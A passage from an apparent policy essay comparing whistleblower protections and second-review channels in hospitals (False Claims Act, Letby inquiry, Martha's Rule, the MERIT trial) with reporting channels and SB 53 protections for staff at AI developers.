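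The penalties for retaliation also vary. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, 2022) counted 35 states with a statute that forbids firing workers for reporting unlawful activity. In most of these states, workers can recover only what they lost, and few allow punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the employer. The federal workplace safety law of 1970 also forbids retaliation against workers who complain to the safety regulator, but employers face no fine for breaking it. In 1990, fewer than 10% of the regulator's inspectors said that workers could definitely complain without fear.

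### Rewards for reporting fraud

Some American health workers can receive far more than compensation. Under the False Claims Act, which Congress strengthened in 1986, anyone who knows that a company has overbilled the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The company may have to pay back three times what it took. The whistleblower's share is 15–25% if the government joins the case and 25–30% if it does not.

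The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record total of more than $6.8 billion for the year to September 2025, of which over $5.7 billion concerned health care. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits that year, up from 980 the year before. Not all of the money has been collected, because the total includes judgments under appeal, among them one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* by TAF, a group that supports the False Claims Act.

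These rewards favour some kinds of warning over others. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, models the decision to sue. In simplified form, a whistleblower and their lawyer go ahead when

chance of winning × whistleblower's share × money recovered > cost of suing

Suppose a hospital billed Medicare $10 million for scans it never did, and the government could recover $30 million. If a whistleblower has a one-in-four chance of winning a 20% share, the suit is worth $1.5 million to them on average, enough to interest a good lawyer. Now suppose the same hospital has too few nurses on one ward at night, and patients are dying. If every bill is accurate, there is no false claim, so the whistleblower's reward is zero regardless of how many patients die.

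Some dangers do produce a false bill. Unnecessary surgery can both defraud Medicare and endanger the patient, and the Justice Department lists medically unnecessary care among its three main areas of success in health care. Leder-Luis cites research in which hospitals did fewer angioplasties, a procedure to open blocked arteries, once they came under investigation, and in which enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices. In his own study of four groups of large, successful Medicare cases, he compares the types of care in question with similar care that the lawsuits did not affect. He estimates that the suits reduced Medicare spending on those types of care by $18.9 billion over five years, compared with $1.9 billion in settlements. He chose some of the biggest winning cases, so a typical suit probably deters much less.

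Whatever the size of the reward, the False Claims Act has an advantage over British law because a suit under it addresses the wrongdoing itself and puts the evidence in front of government lawyers who can act on it. A British tribunal considers only how the employer treated the worker. Francis saw no case for paying NHS staff who report, but the American experience suggests that people respond strongly to a channel backed by money and legal power. Such a channel may also draw their attention away from hazards that cost the government nothing.

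The Act also forbids retaliation, but it protects only people who were trying to stop false claims. Brook Jackson's case shows how much that can leave out. In September 2020 she became a regional director of trials at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She soon worried that staff were breaking the trial's rules, and urged her managers to stop enrolling volunteers until they had fixed the problems. About two weeks into the job, she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit", and started enrolling again the next day.

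Jackson sued in January 2021, alleging fraud and retaliation. The government had the fraud claims dismissed, arguing that they lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy. The trial judge dismissed the retaliation claim because her complaint did not adequately show that she had done something the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew about it. The appeal court upheld both decisions on 13 November in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson versus United States* (Willett, 2026). In almost six years of litigation, no federal court has made a factual finding on why Ventavia fired her. Under a law meant to protect people who report danger, a court would have had to consider the retaliation whether or not her concerns about the clinical trial were sound.

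Whistleblower suits have also faced constitutional challenges. Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeal court overturned a Florida judge's ruling that such suits are unconstitutional. The court left other constitutional objections undecided, and Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* predicts that someone will ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

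### Fewer injuries where firing became costly

None of this shows whether protecting whistleblowers makes anyone safer. Johnson and colleagues tried to test this by studying what happened when American states made retaliation more expensive. Their study covers workers in all industries, not just hospitals, and counts injuries to workers, whereas most hospital whistleblowers are worried about patients.

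American employers can traditionally dismiss a worker for any reason. In 1959, state courts began to make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. Later rulings extended it to workers who had claimed compensation for an injury (1973) and to whistleblowers (1981). Only California had the exception in 1970; 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Workers who sued under it could seek punitive damages.

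The staggered timing lets researchers compare states that had just adopted the exception with states that had not. In its fullest form, the comparison is

log of injury rate = β × (exception in force) + state effect + effect of that year in that region + state's own trend + controls

The state effect removes lasting differences, such as one state having more mines than another. The regional year effect removes anything that affected neighbouring states at the same time, such as a recession. β measures how much injuries changed when a state adopted the exception. In the simplest version, with only state and year effects, β was −0.137, a fall of 12.8%. The estimate stayed similar as the researchers added the other terms, and they put the overall effect at 11–13%.

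This kind of comparison can mislead if the states that adopted the exception were already getting safer. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of that in the years before adoption, and injuries dropped within a year afterward. Judges could create the exception only when a suitable lawsuit came before them, which makes its timing closer to chance than the timing of legislation would be.

Another strength is that the researchers measured serious accidents through inspections that the law requires after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three in hospital, rather than through workers' reports of hazards. They found nearly the same effect in a separate count of deaths at work, which are hard to hide. If the exception had made people readier to report serious accidents, that would have pushed the inspection measure up, but it went down.

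| Protection against being fired | Serious accidents | Deaths at work |
|---|---|---|
| Court-made exception, with punitive damages | 12.8% fewer | about 12.5% fewer |
| Whistleblower statutes | 8.3% fewer, but the estimate varied with the method | No reliable effect |
| Statutes for workers who claim injury compensation | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The court-made exception and the statutes forbid much the same conduct and differ mainly in how much an employer stands to lose. Statutes that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than those that did not. The exception worked better where workers had a trade union, perhaps because unions explain the law and help people use it.

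Better compliance with safety rules may explain part of the fall. After a state adopted the exception, the violations inspectors found outside construction were about 13.5% less serious in the most demanding version of the analysis, though simpler versions gave a small effect that could be chance. The researchers estimate that the exception accounts for about 14% of the decline in American workplace death rates between 1980 and 1994.

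A newer study, *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* by Bozos and colleagues, found similar results for state laws that make it easier to dismiss lawsuits meant to silence critics. It compared sites owned by the same company in different states, which rules out better-run owners as the explanation for the safer sites. Injuries fell at the sites in states that passed such laws, and fell further where the law was stronger.

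Patients may not benefit in the same way. A factory that injures its workers pays higher insurance premiums and may face an inspection, so the threat of a report or a claim gives it a direct financial reason to fix the hazard. An understaffed ward, however, may cost the hospital nothing until somebody sues. The court-made exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, not only whistleblowers, so Johnson and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect came from each. I expect the effect to be smaller for warnings about patients, though probably not zero.

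### What a better law would change

In 2026, members of Congress proposed a federal law for health workers, the *Patient Safety and Whistleblower Protections Act*, with Senate and House versions (US House of Representatives, 2026). Its terms address many of the weaknesses in these cases.

| | UK Act | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Workers, and some people supplied by another body | Health practitioners, including contractors and people who have left |
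| Burden of proof | A worker claiming dismissal must show that the disclosure was the main reason | Any punishment within 180 days counts as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise |
| Speed | Interim relief within days, otherwise a long wait | The worker must first complain to the state regulator and wait up to 180 days |
| Remedy | Compensation, with no upper limit | Losses, legal costs and up to $1 million in punitive damages |
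| Regulator | May look into the hazard but usually cannot protect the worker | Receives the complaint before the lawsuit |

The evidence is strongest for the size of the remedy because Johnson and colleagues could test it. The evidence for the other features comes from individual cases and whistleblowers' own accounts. Coverage matters because a claim from someone outside the Act fails before anyone looks at the facts, as Day's nearly did. The bill would cover a doctor in his position but seems to leave out porters, cleaners and clerks, who sometimes see things that doctors miss. Lawmakers who protect staff at AI developers, as California did with SB 53, also have to decide whom to cover.

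Moving the burden of proof to the employer helps most when the employer holds all the documents. But the bill would also give six months of protection to anyone who raised a concern to head off action over poor performance, and an employer could wait until the six months had passed before retaliating.

The compulsory complaint to a regulator would delay compensation, but it might help patients more than anything else in the bill, because an outside body would have to look at the ward. The bill would also require hospitals that treat Medicare patients to set up an anonymous reporting channel and a process for investigating and addressing the reports it receives. In Britain, several prescribed persons told Grant Thornton that they do not investigate every concern or have no power over how employers treat whistleblowers. Some participants wanted a new body that could investigate retaliation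 and fine employers for it. Without such a body, a trust that loses at a tribunal pays the worker, often out of public money, and the manager responsible may face no consequences.

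## What happens after a warning is raised, and can the response be improved?

Whistleblower laws mostly leave the hospital to decide what to do about the hazard, and the people deciding are often the ones whose choices prompted the warning. Senior doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England suspected that a nurse was harming babies, but the hospital did not call the police until nearly two years after the first deaths. One way to improve the response is to let a worried person call in a second team, as English hospitals now do under Martha's Rule, a scheme that both staff and families can use.

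### The Countess of Chester Hospital

Deaths on the hospital's neonatal unit rose in 2015 and 2016. Juries later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse there, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, and she is serving 15 whole-life terms. *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies* (Melley, 2026) reports that she maintains her innocence and that dozens of scientists have questioned the evidence against her. Judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024.

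Lucy Letby's convictions stand, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send doubtful cases back to the appeal court, is reviewing them. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and the police opened a formal inquiry on 21 August, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. In November her lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence (IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026)).

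A public inquiry led by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall examined how the hospital handled the warnings, not whether Letby was guilty. Senior managers asked Thirlwall to pause the inquiry while the CCRC considered the case. She refused, saying that she would report a total failure of safeguarding whatever the CCRC decided (Patient Safety Learning). Her report came out on 15 September 2026.

Some doctors suspected Letby early. Elizabeth Newby, a consultant, told the inquiry that senior colleagues approached her about Letby after a baby girl died in October 2015. Newby found it hard to comprehend that a health worker might be responsible, but thought her colleagues' concerns should have led to a call to the police (Jersey Evening Post's *Consultants’ concerns over Letby should have led to calling police*).

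The hospital's risk department also had a warning. According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024), Ms Lawrence, who worked in the department, read that Letby was a common factor in most of the deaths. She asked her predecessor for advice and then went to Ms Millward, the head of risk and safety. Lawrence remembers Millward as dismissive, while Millward remembers advising her not to talk about it more publicly because it was unproven, and coming away with the impression that the executives already knew and were looking into it.

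Both accounts could be honest. The pattern was a good reason to investigate, but it proved nothing, since a nurse who works many shifts will be present at many deaths. Millward therefore had reason to worry about gossip. Millward's belief that the executives were already investigating resembles the assumption at Bristol that somebody else was checking.

The consultants told the inquiry that executives strongly resisted their concerns and opposed involving the police until May 2017. Tony Chambers, the chief executive at the time, gave a different account in a reply that HSJ published, saying he was not aware that the consultants had raised anything with the inspectors who visited in February 2016. A review of the deaths up to January 2016 had found some themes that affected more than one baby, but none that applied to every case.

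The hospital moved Letby off the unit in July 2016. She lodged a grievance, which the trust upheld, and managers told the consultants to apologise to her. Whatever the truth about Letby, the consultants apologised for raising a safety concern before the police had looked at it.

Managers did commission outside opinions, including a review by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health. Ian Harvey, the medical director, told the inquiry that he could understand the consultants' anger about the college's report, because it did not reflect what they recalled telling the college (Thirlwall Inquiry (2025)). According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry found that the college should have known as soon as it was commissioned that this was a matter for the police, and that the trust had engaged in "an exercise in spin"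 to avoid calling them. The outside reviewers were independent, but the executives whose judgement was in dispute had chosen them and decided what to ask.

Doctors and nurses also made mistakes. Some concerns never reached managers, and Melley quotes Thirlwall's finding of a "complete failure at all levels" to start safeguarding procedures. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) reports that nobody seems to have understood that such procedures require only a suspicion, not certainty of guilt.

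Some of the inquiry's conclusions depend on the convictions. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, the inquiry found that two newborn babies would not have died, and five others would not have been harmed, if the hospital had removed Letby sooner. That cannot be right if she harmed nobody. The criticism of how managers handled the warnings holds either way. If Letby was guilty, an early investigation would have protected babies. If she was innocent, investigators could have looked for another cause of the deaths while records and memories were fresh, which might have spared her a wrongful conviction. The best reason to have someone else investigate was that the executives did not know whether she was guilty.

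The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* would take much of that choice away from managers. By 31 March 2027, NHS England must produce a one-page protocol for suspicions that a health worker has deliberately harmed a patient. It must state that neither the manager's own belief in the suspicion nor any doubt felt by the person who raised it is relevant. Managers must act at once on a concern raised in good faith. They may do nothing only if it is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that assessment. Employment contracts will require staff to follow the protocol, and every trust must have a fixed route for reporting worrying patterns in its data to senior management.

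Most speaking-up reforms try to change the person who might speak, but this protocol sets out what the person who hears the warning should do. Deliberate harm by health workers is very rare, so most suspicions will probably be mistaken. Because the protocol provides for moving the suspected person away from patients during the investigation, an innocent nurse could lose months of her career to a colleague's honest mistake. The protocol also covers only deliberate harm, so it would not apply to Donnelly's complaint about short-staffing at Stafford.

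### Training staff to speak up

Hospitals more often respond to a failure like Chester's by training staff to speak up. A typical course teaches a script, such as stating what you see, saying why it worries you and asking what the other person thinks. Before their study of guardians, Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 papers, largely about this type of intervention, in a separate article published in Health Policy in 2021. The results were mixed, and the reviewers found flaws in the papers that make the successes hard to trust. A doctor may feel more confident after a course without behaving any differently on the ward.

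Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) ran a better test in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. They randomly assigned 71 practising, fully trained anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, actors playing a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for a challenge. The researchers recorded what the anaesthetists did, rather than relying on what they said they would do.

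Those who had taken the workshop first were not reliably more likely to speak up. The researchers concluded that education alone did not work for this group. With about 35 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. For example, if half of the untrained doctors spoke up, it could reliably detect an improvement only if training raised the share to about 80%. The result of one workshop is also weak evidence about the effect of years of practice in a team that trains together. Still, hospitals that rely on a short course should not expect a large change in behaviour.

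The anaesthetists' explanations may be more useful than the main result. They often said they were held back by uncertainty about whether there was a problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. They also said that getting a second opinion helped. A doctor who is 40% sure that a surgeon is making a mistake has weak grounds for confronting the surgeon but strong grounds for asking somebody else to look.

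### A right to a second review

A second-review right entitles a worried person to have a decision promptly re-examined by people who did not make it. That person decides when to use the right. At the Countess of Chester, second opinions were available, but the executives, not the consultants, had the power to commission them. An English guardian can press for a response, but usually only from the same managers.

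Such a right directly addresses the belief that speaking up is futile. It guarantees that somebody without a stake in the first decision will review the case, though the second team may not agree with the concern. That matters in the NHS, given the action gap in its staff survey. The right may also reduce fear, because asking for a review is a smaller step than accusing a colleague of being wrong.

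The reviewers need to act quickly, unlike a tribunal, which re-examines decisions only after the patient has recovered or died. They also need enough expertise to judge the case and enough standing for the first team to listen. Hospitals already had such a group in the critical care outreach team, usually experienced intensive-care nurses who visit patients on ordinary wards. An AI developer that wanted to give engineers a second review of release decisions would have to create an equivalent.

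### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis at King's College Hospital in London and died in August 2021. Her parents had told staff they were worried. In 2022 a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her mother, Merope Mills, campaigned for a right to a second opinion, and NHS England began introducing Martha's Rule at 143 hospital sites in 2024. By September 2025 the rule had reached every acute hospital in England.

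The process has few steps:

1. At least once a day, ward staff ask patients, or their families, whether they feel better or worse, and act on the answer in a set way.
2. If somebody thinks a patient is deteriorating, they normally tell the ward's nurses or doctors first.
3. If they think the ward is not responding properly, they can call the outreach team at any hour. The hospital advertises the number to patients and families. Any member of staff can use the same route, including a junior nurse who disagrees with a consultant.
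4. A clinician from the other team assesses how urgent the problem is and, where necessary, examines the patient.
5. The team recommends a change of treatment, arranges a move to intensive care, or explains why the present plan is sound.

The caller doesn't have to prove anything or name the person at fault. In principle, a nurse who calls because a child "looks wrong" has done enough to get a second clinician involved.

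NHS England's first figures cover September and October 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 573 | 100% |
| Needed a review for acute deterioration | 286 | 50% |
| Led to a change of treatment on the ward | 57 | 10% |
| Led to an urgent transfer to intensive care | 14 | 2% |

By the end of June 2025, the total had reached 4,906 calls. NHS England counted 241 potentially life-saving interventions among them, or about 5%, including urgent transfers to intensive care. Families made nearly three-quarters of the calls. Staff may be reluctant to go over a consultant's head, or they may simply still ring the outreach team as usual, as they could at many hospitals before the rule existed.

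The fourteen transfers in two months are a more direct result than anything in the guardians' statistics, because in each one a patient's care changed after a call. However, "potentially" covers some patients who would have reached intensive care an hour later without the call and others who might have recovered on the ward. There was no comparison with hospitals without the rule, so we cannot tell from the figures how many people are alive because of it.

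### The MERIT trial

Researchers in Australia had already run a randomised trial, known as MERIT, of a very similar idea. From the 1990s, some hospitals there set up medical emergency teams, which staff could call when a patient was getting worse, without waiting for the patient's heart to stop. Hillman and colleagues (2005) describe the trial in *Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System*.

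Of the 23 hospitals that took part, 12 were randomly assigned to introduce a team and 11 kept their usual cardiac-arrest team. After two months of baseline measurement, the 12 spent four months setting up the team and teaching staff when to call it. The researchers then compared the two groups for six months. Staff were to call if a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure or consciousness crossed a set limit. They could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient who met none of the other criteria, which gave any nurse on the ward the right to a second review.

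| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | Medical emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Cardiac arrest, unexpected death or unplanned intensive-care admission | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive-care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Staff in the hospitals with a team called for help almost three times as often, but every patient outcome was only slightly better, by margins that chance could easily explain. For the combined outcome, the p-value was 0.64, so a difference at least that large would occur about two times in three even if the teams had no effect.

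The trial also shows why Martha's Rule needs a comparison group. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell between the baseline and the study period across the two groups combined. A hospital that introduced a team without a control group might have credited the team with all of the improvement.

MERIT and the Martha's Rule figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Most of the combined outcome in MERIT, an Australian study, was unplanned admissions to intensive care, which counted as failures, whereas NHS England counts an urgent transfer to intensive care as a success. A nurse who gets a patient moved in time therefore improves the English figures but worsens MERIT's combined outcome. MERIT's separate count of deaths avoids this problem, but it was based on fewer events.

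Martha's Rule could be saving a few lives in every large hospital without a trial like MERIT detecting it. At MERIT's rate of unexpected deaths under usual care, a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year would have 59 such deaths. The English figures work out at about 3.4 calls a month for each of the first 143 sites, or 41 a year, assuming that every site was reporting throughout. If 5% of those calls lead to a potentially life-saving intervention, that is two patients a year. Even if both would otherwise have died, unexpected deaths would fall by only about 3%. MERIT found 10% fewer unexpected deaths and could not distinguish that from chance, and the researchers acknowledged that the trial had too little statistical power.

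There is also evidence that staff underused the teams. In the 12 hospitals, they had called the team to only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, even though nurses had a number to ring, clear criteria and four months of preparation. Cardiac-arrest teams in the other 11 hospitals sometimes went to patients whose hearts had not stopped, which narrowed the difference between the groups.

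*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen et al., 2009) reanalyzed data from the MERIT trial. Where a larger share of calls came early, before an arrest or death, there were fewer arrests and unexpected deaths. Each increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions. The share of early calls was not randomly assigned, so hospitals where nurses call early may be better at noticing deterioration in general. But the result fits the idea that a right to call for a review works only when people use it in time.

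*Rapid Response Teams* (Chan and colleagues, 2010) combined 18 studies with nearly 1.3 million admissions and found a similar result. The teams were associated with about a third fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care among adults, but with no reliable fall in hospital deaths. Part of the drop in arrests could come from teams agreeing with dying patients and their families not to attempt resuscitation, which is often good care but does not prevent deaths.

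There is strong evidence that a right to a second review gets more cases looked at, and fair evidence that some patients receive better treatment as a result. Nobody has shown that it lowers the death rate of a whole hospital. Nor has anyone shown that guardians or training affect what happens to patients, and neither has been tested in a trial as demanding as MERIT.

### What the reviews cost

The teams in MERIT received 5.6 more calls per 1,000 admissions than the usual arrest teams, which would be 280 extra calls a year at a hospital with 50,000 annual admissions. If each call took three people half an hour, the extra calls would take 420 staff hours a year, roughly a quarter of one full-time job. The combined outcome was 0.55 events per 1,000 admissions lower with a team. If that difference was real, there were about ten extra calls for every event avoided. If it was due to chance, the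 trial detected no benefit from the extra calls.

Martha's Rule has taken less staff time so far, at less than one call a week for each hospital. About half of the early calls did not concern acute deterioration. These were not necessarily all false alarms, since a family who cannot get an explanation from a doctor may have a genuine complaint about care, but they still take up a clinician's time. When the team comes from intensive care, patients there also have fewer staff until it returns, which a count of hours does not include.

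More calls would bring more false alarms, and hospitals might be tempted to discourage calling. People who feel foolish for calling about a patient who was fine may not call about the next one. A hospital can screen calls by telephone, as many outreach teams do, but strict screening restores its power to refuse them.

False alarms do far more harm when a warning accuses a person than when it concerns a patient's condition. An outreach nurse who visits a child who turns out to be recovering loses half an hour and may slightly annoy the ward doctor. But if managers remove a nurse from a unit because of a mistaken suspicion, she may lose her reputation and her colleagues' trust, even if investigators clear her. Martha's Rule can therefore reasonably set a very low threshold for a review. Thirlwall's protocol sets the threshold almost as low for accusations, which makes sense only if the investigation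 that follows is quick and fair to the accused.

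## What channels and legal protections do staff at AI developers have?

A junior nurse in an English hospital can phone a second team at any hour if the first isn't listening. At some AI companies, an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can report it anonymously to the compliance department, and a 2025 California law protects certain staff who give certain kinds of warning. These measures are all recent, and in early 2024 people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company.

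### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. In May 2024 it came out that OpenAI made departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company, if they wanted to keep equity that had already vested. William Saunders, a former safety researcher at the company, described the terms to a Senate committee that September. People who refused to sign lost all their equity, and those who signed also had to keep the agreement secret (San Francisco Public Press). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

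Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms, and it has since removed them, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up federal rewards for reporting securities violations (Longterm Wiki).

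In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that "block us from voicing our concerns", and said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct. They asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

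Staff have since gained parts of what the letter asked for. Some companies now let staff report concerns anonymously, and California's attorney general also takes reports. The closest equivalent to the independent organisation the letter requested is Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Germany. Insiders can use it to ask outside experts a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The experts can say whether a concern makes sense, but they have no power over the company.

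### What the companies have published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Anthropic later published a narrower one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, recorded in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that was not public.

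The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has also scored the policies themselves in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The figures below are its scores for each item, out of 10.

| | Overall average | Range of people protected | Ease of finding the policy | Information on outside reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
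| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The top three are too close to rank, and none reached half marks. The scores date from November 2025, before OpenAI rewrote its policy and Anthropic published one, so both would probably score higher now. For companies that kept their policies private, the Future of Life Institute relied partly on what they chose to disclose. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic had described its protections in a survey response. Google's high score also seems inconsistent with an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which put Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three (AIWI's *AI Companies*).

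A more recent but less detailed comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), graded nine companies on governance and accountability in general. The best grade was a B, and four companies got an F.

### How OpenAI's policy works

OpenAI's 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced a three-page document. It covers employees, contractors and interns, and divides concerns into two kinds. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy. "AI Safety Concerns" are good-faith worries that the company's technology could harm people, such as gaps in testing before a launch. Staff can report either kind to the compliance team or use an anonymous "Integrity Line", which the same team manages. OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify an anonymous caller.

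The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30. If the report concerned something like retaliation or harassment, investigators may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Hospital guardians have struggled to learn of detriment that comes after a case closes, so a planned check is a good idea.

Safety concerns go through a different process, for which the policy sets none of those deadlines. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, the team can close the matter. If not, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. The policy says this is not a formal investigation. It also tells staff that if colleagues made a decision in good faith after proper debate, "disagreement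 alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

This makes sense because researchers at a frontier developer disagree about risk every day, and a company cannot reopen every decision that somebody dislikes. But the compliance team checks only how the decision was made, whereas an outreach nurse called under Martha's Rule examines the patient. An engineer who believes that well-informed executives have made a dangerous choice therefore has little to gain from the team's review. The engineer also cannot insist on reaching the board's safety committee, because the compliance team decides whether to escalate. NHS guardians, despite their weakness, can go straight to the chief executive and report to the board themselves.

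The policy says that staff are always free to report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and it names Congress, several federal agencies and the California attorney general's hotline. But it lists "media leaks" among the misconduct that staff should report, and only an appendix on European law allows for disclosure to the public.

The definition of retaliation also has a gap. It covers subtle acts, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception like this is unavoidable, because otherwise nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review. But it also allows the kind of excuse that British employers give at tribunals.

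AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy, and judged that the new one dealt with eight of them at least in part. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy by then. AIWI's main remaining objections are that staff cannot appeal, that it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives and lawyers, and that the promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. Most American companies employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an internal policy does not usually change that.

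### How Anthropic's policy works

Anthropic's staff have three channels for safety concerns: an alert system for incidents, an open forum for suggestions, and an anonymous line (Anthropic). The anonymous line is for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on when its models need stronger safeguards. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that policy, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI assessed the arrangements. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead. Employees of outside organisations that test Anthropic's models also seem to be able to use the line, which is unusual and useful, since they may spot things that Anthropic's staff miss.

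The officer who receives most reports is therefore also responsible for the policy they concern. The officer's knowledge of the subject helps with technical complaints, but many complaints will imply that the officer missed or allowed something, even if they do not allege misconduct. A hospital would have the same problem if it sent every complaint about a ward to the ward's own consultant. The published policy also does not cover other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under rules it had not made public.

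### Whether staff trust the channels

No major AI developer publishes how many reports it receives, what it did about them or what happened to the people who made them. AIWI contrasts this with the Netherlands, where 54% of the 70 companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. When AIWI asked AI developers in 2025 to publish their policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported.

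In AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey, many insiders did not know about their employer's reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. NHS staff gave Robert Francis the same two reasons for silence, fear and futility. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the results don't show how common these views are.

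AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they report internally, citing research that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, because most people start inside the company. Three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to fix the problem internally. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if going outside were equally risky.

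A better legal reason for the advice is the Supreme Court's ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major US law on financial whistleblowing, does not protect someone who reports only to their employer. An engineer fired for using only the Integrity Line could not rely on that law.

### What SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year count as "large" and have more duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. As of late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections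 in SB 53*. Companies do not have to disclose how much computing power they used, so employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

California law already protected every employee who reported a breach of the law to the government, a manager or a colleague who could investigate. SB 53 added to the breaches they can report, so any employee of a large developer can now tell the attorney general if the company fails to follow its own framework or misleads the public about how it does so.

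The second layer, which covers warnings about dangers that break no law, is much narrower. It protects only a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control of a model that injures someone and a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes damage. Someone who tests whether models can help build weapons is plainly covered. A security engineer probably is, since protecting the weights is part of the job. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be. A contractor hired to attack the model in tests is not covered unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee.

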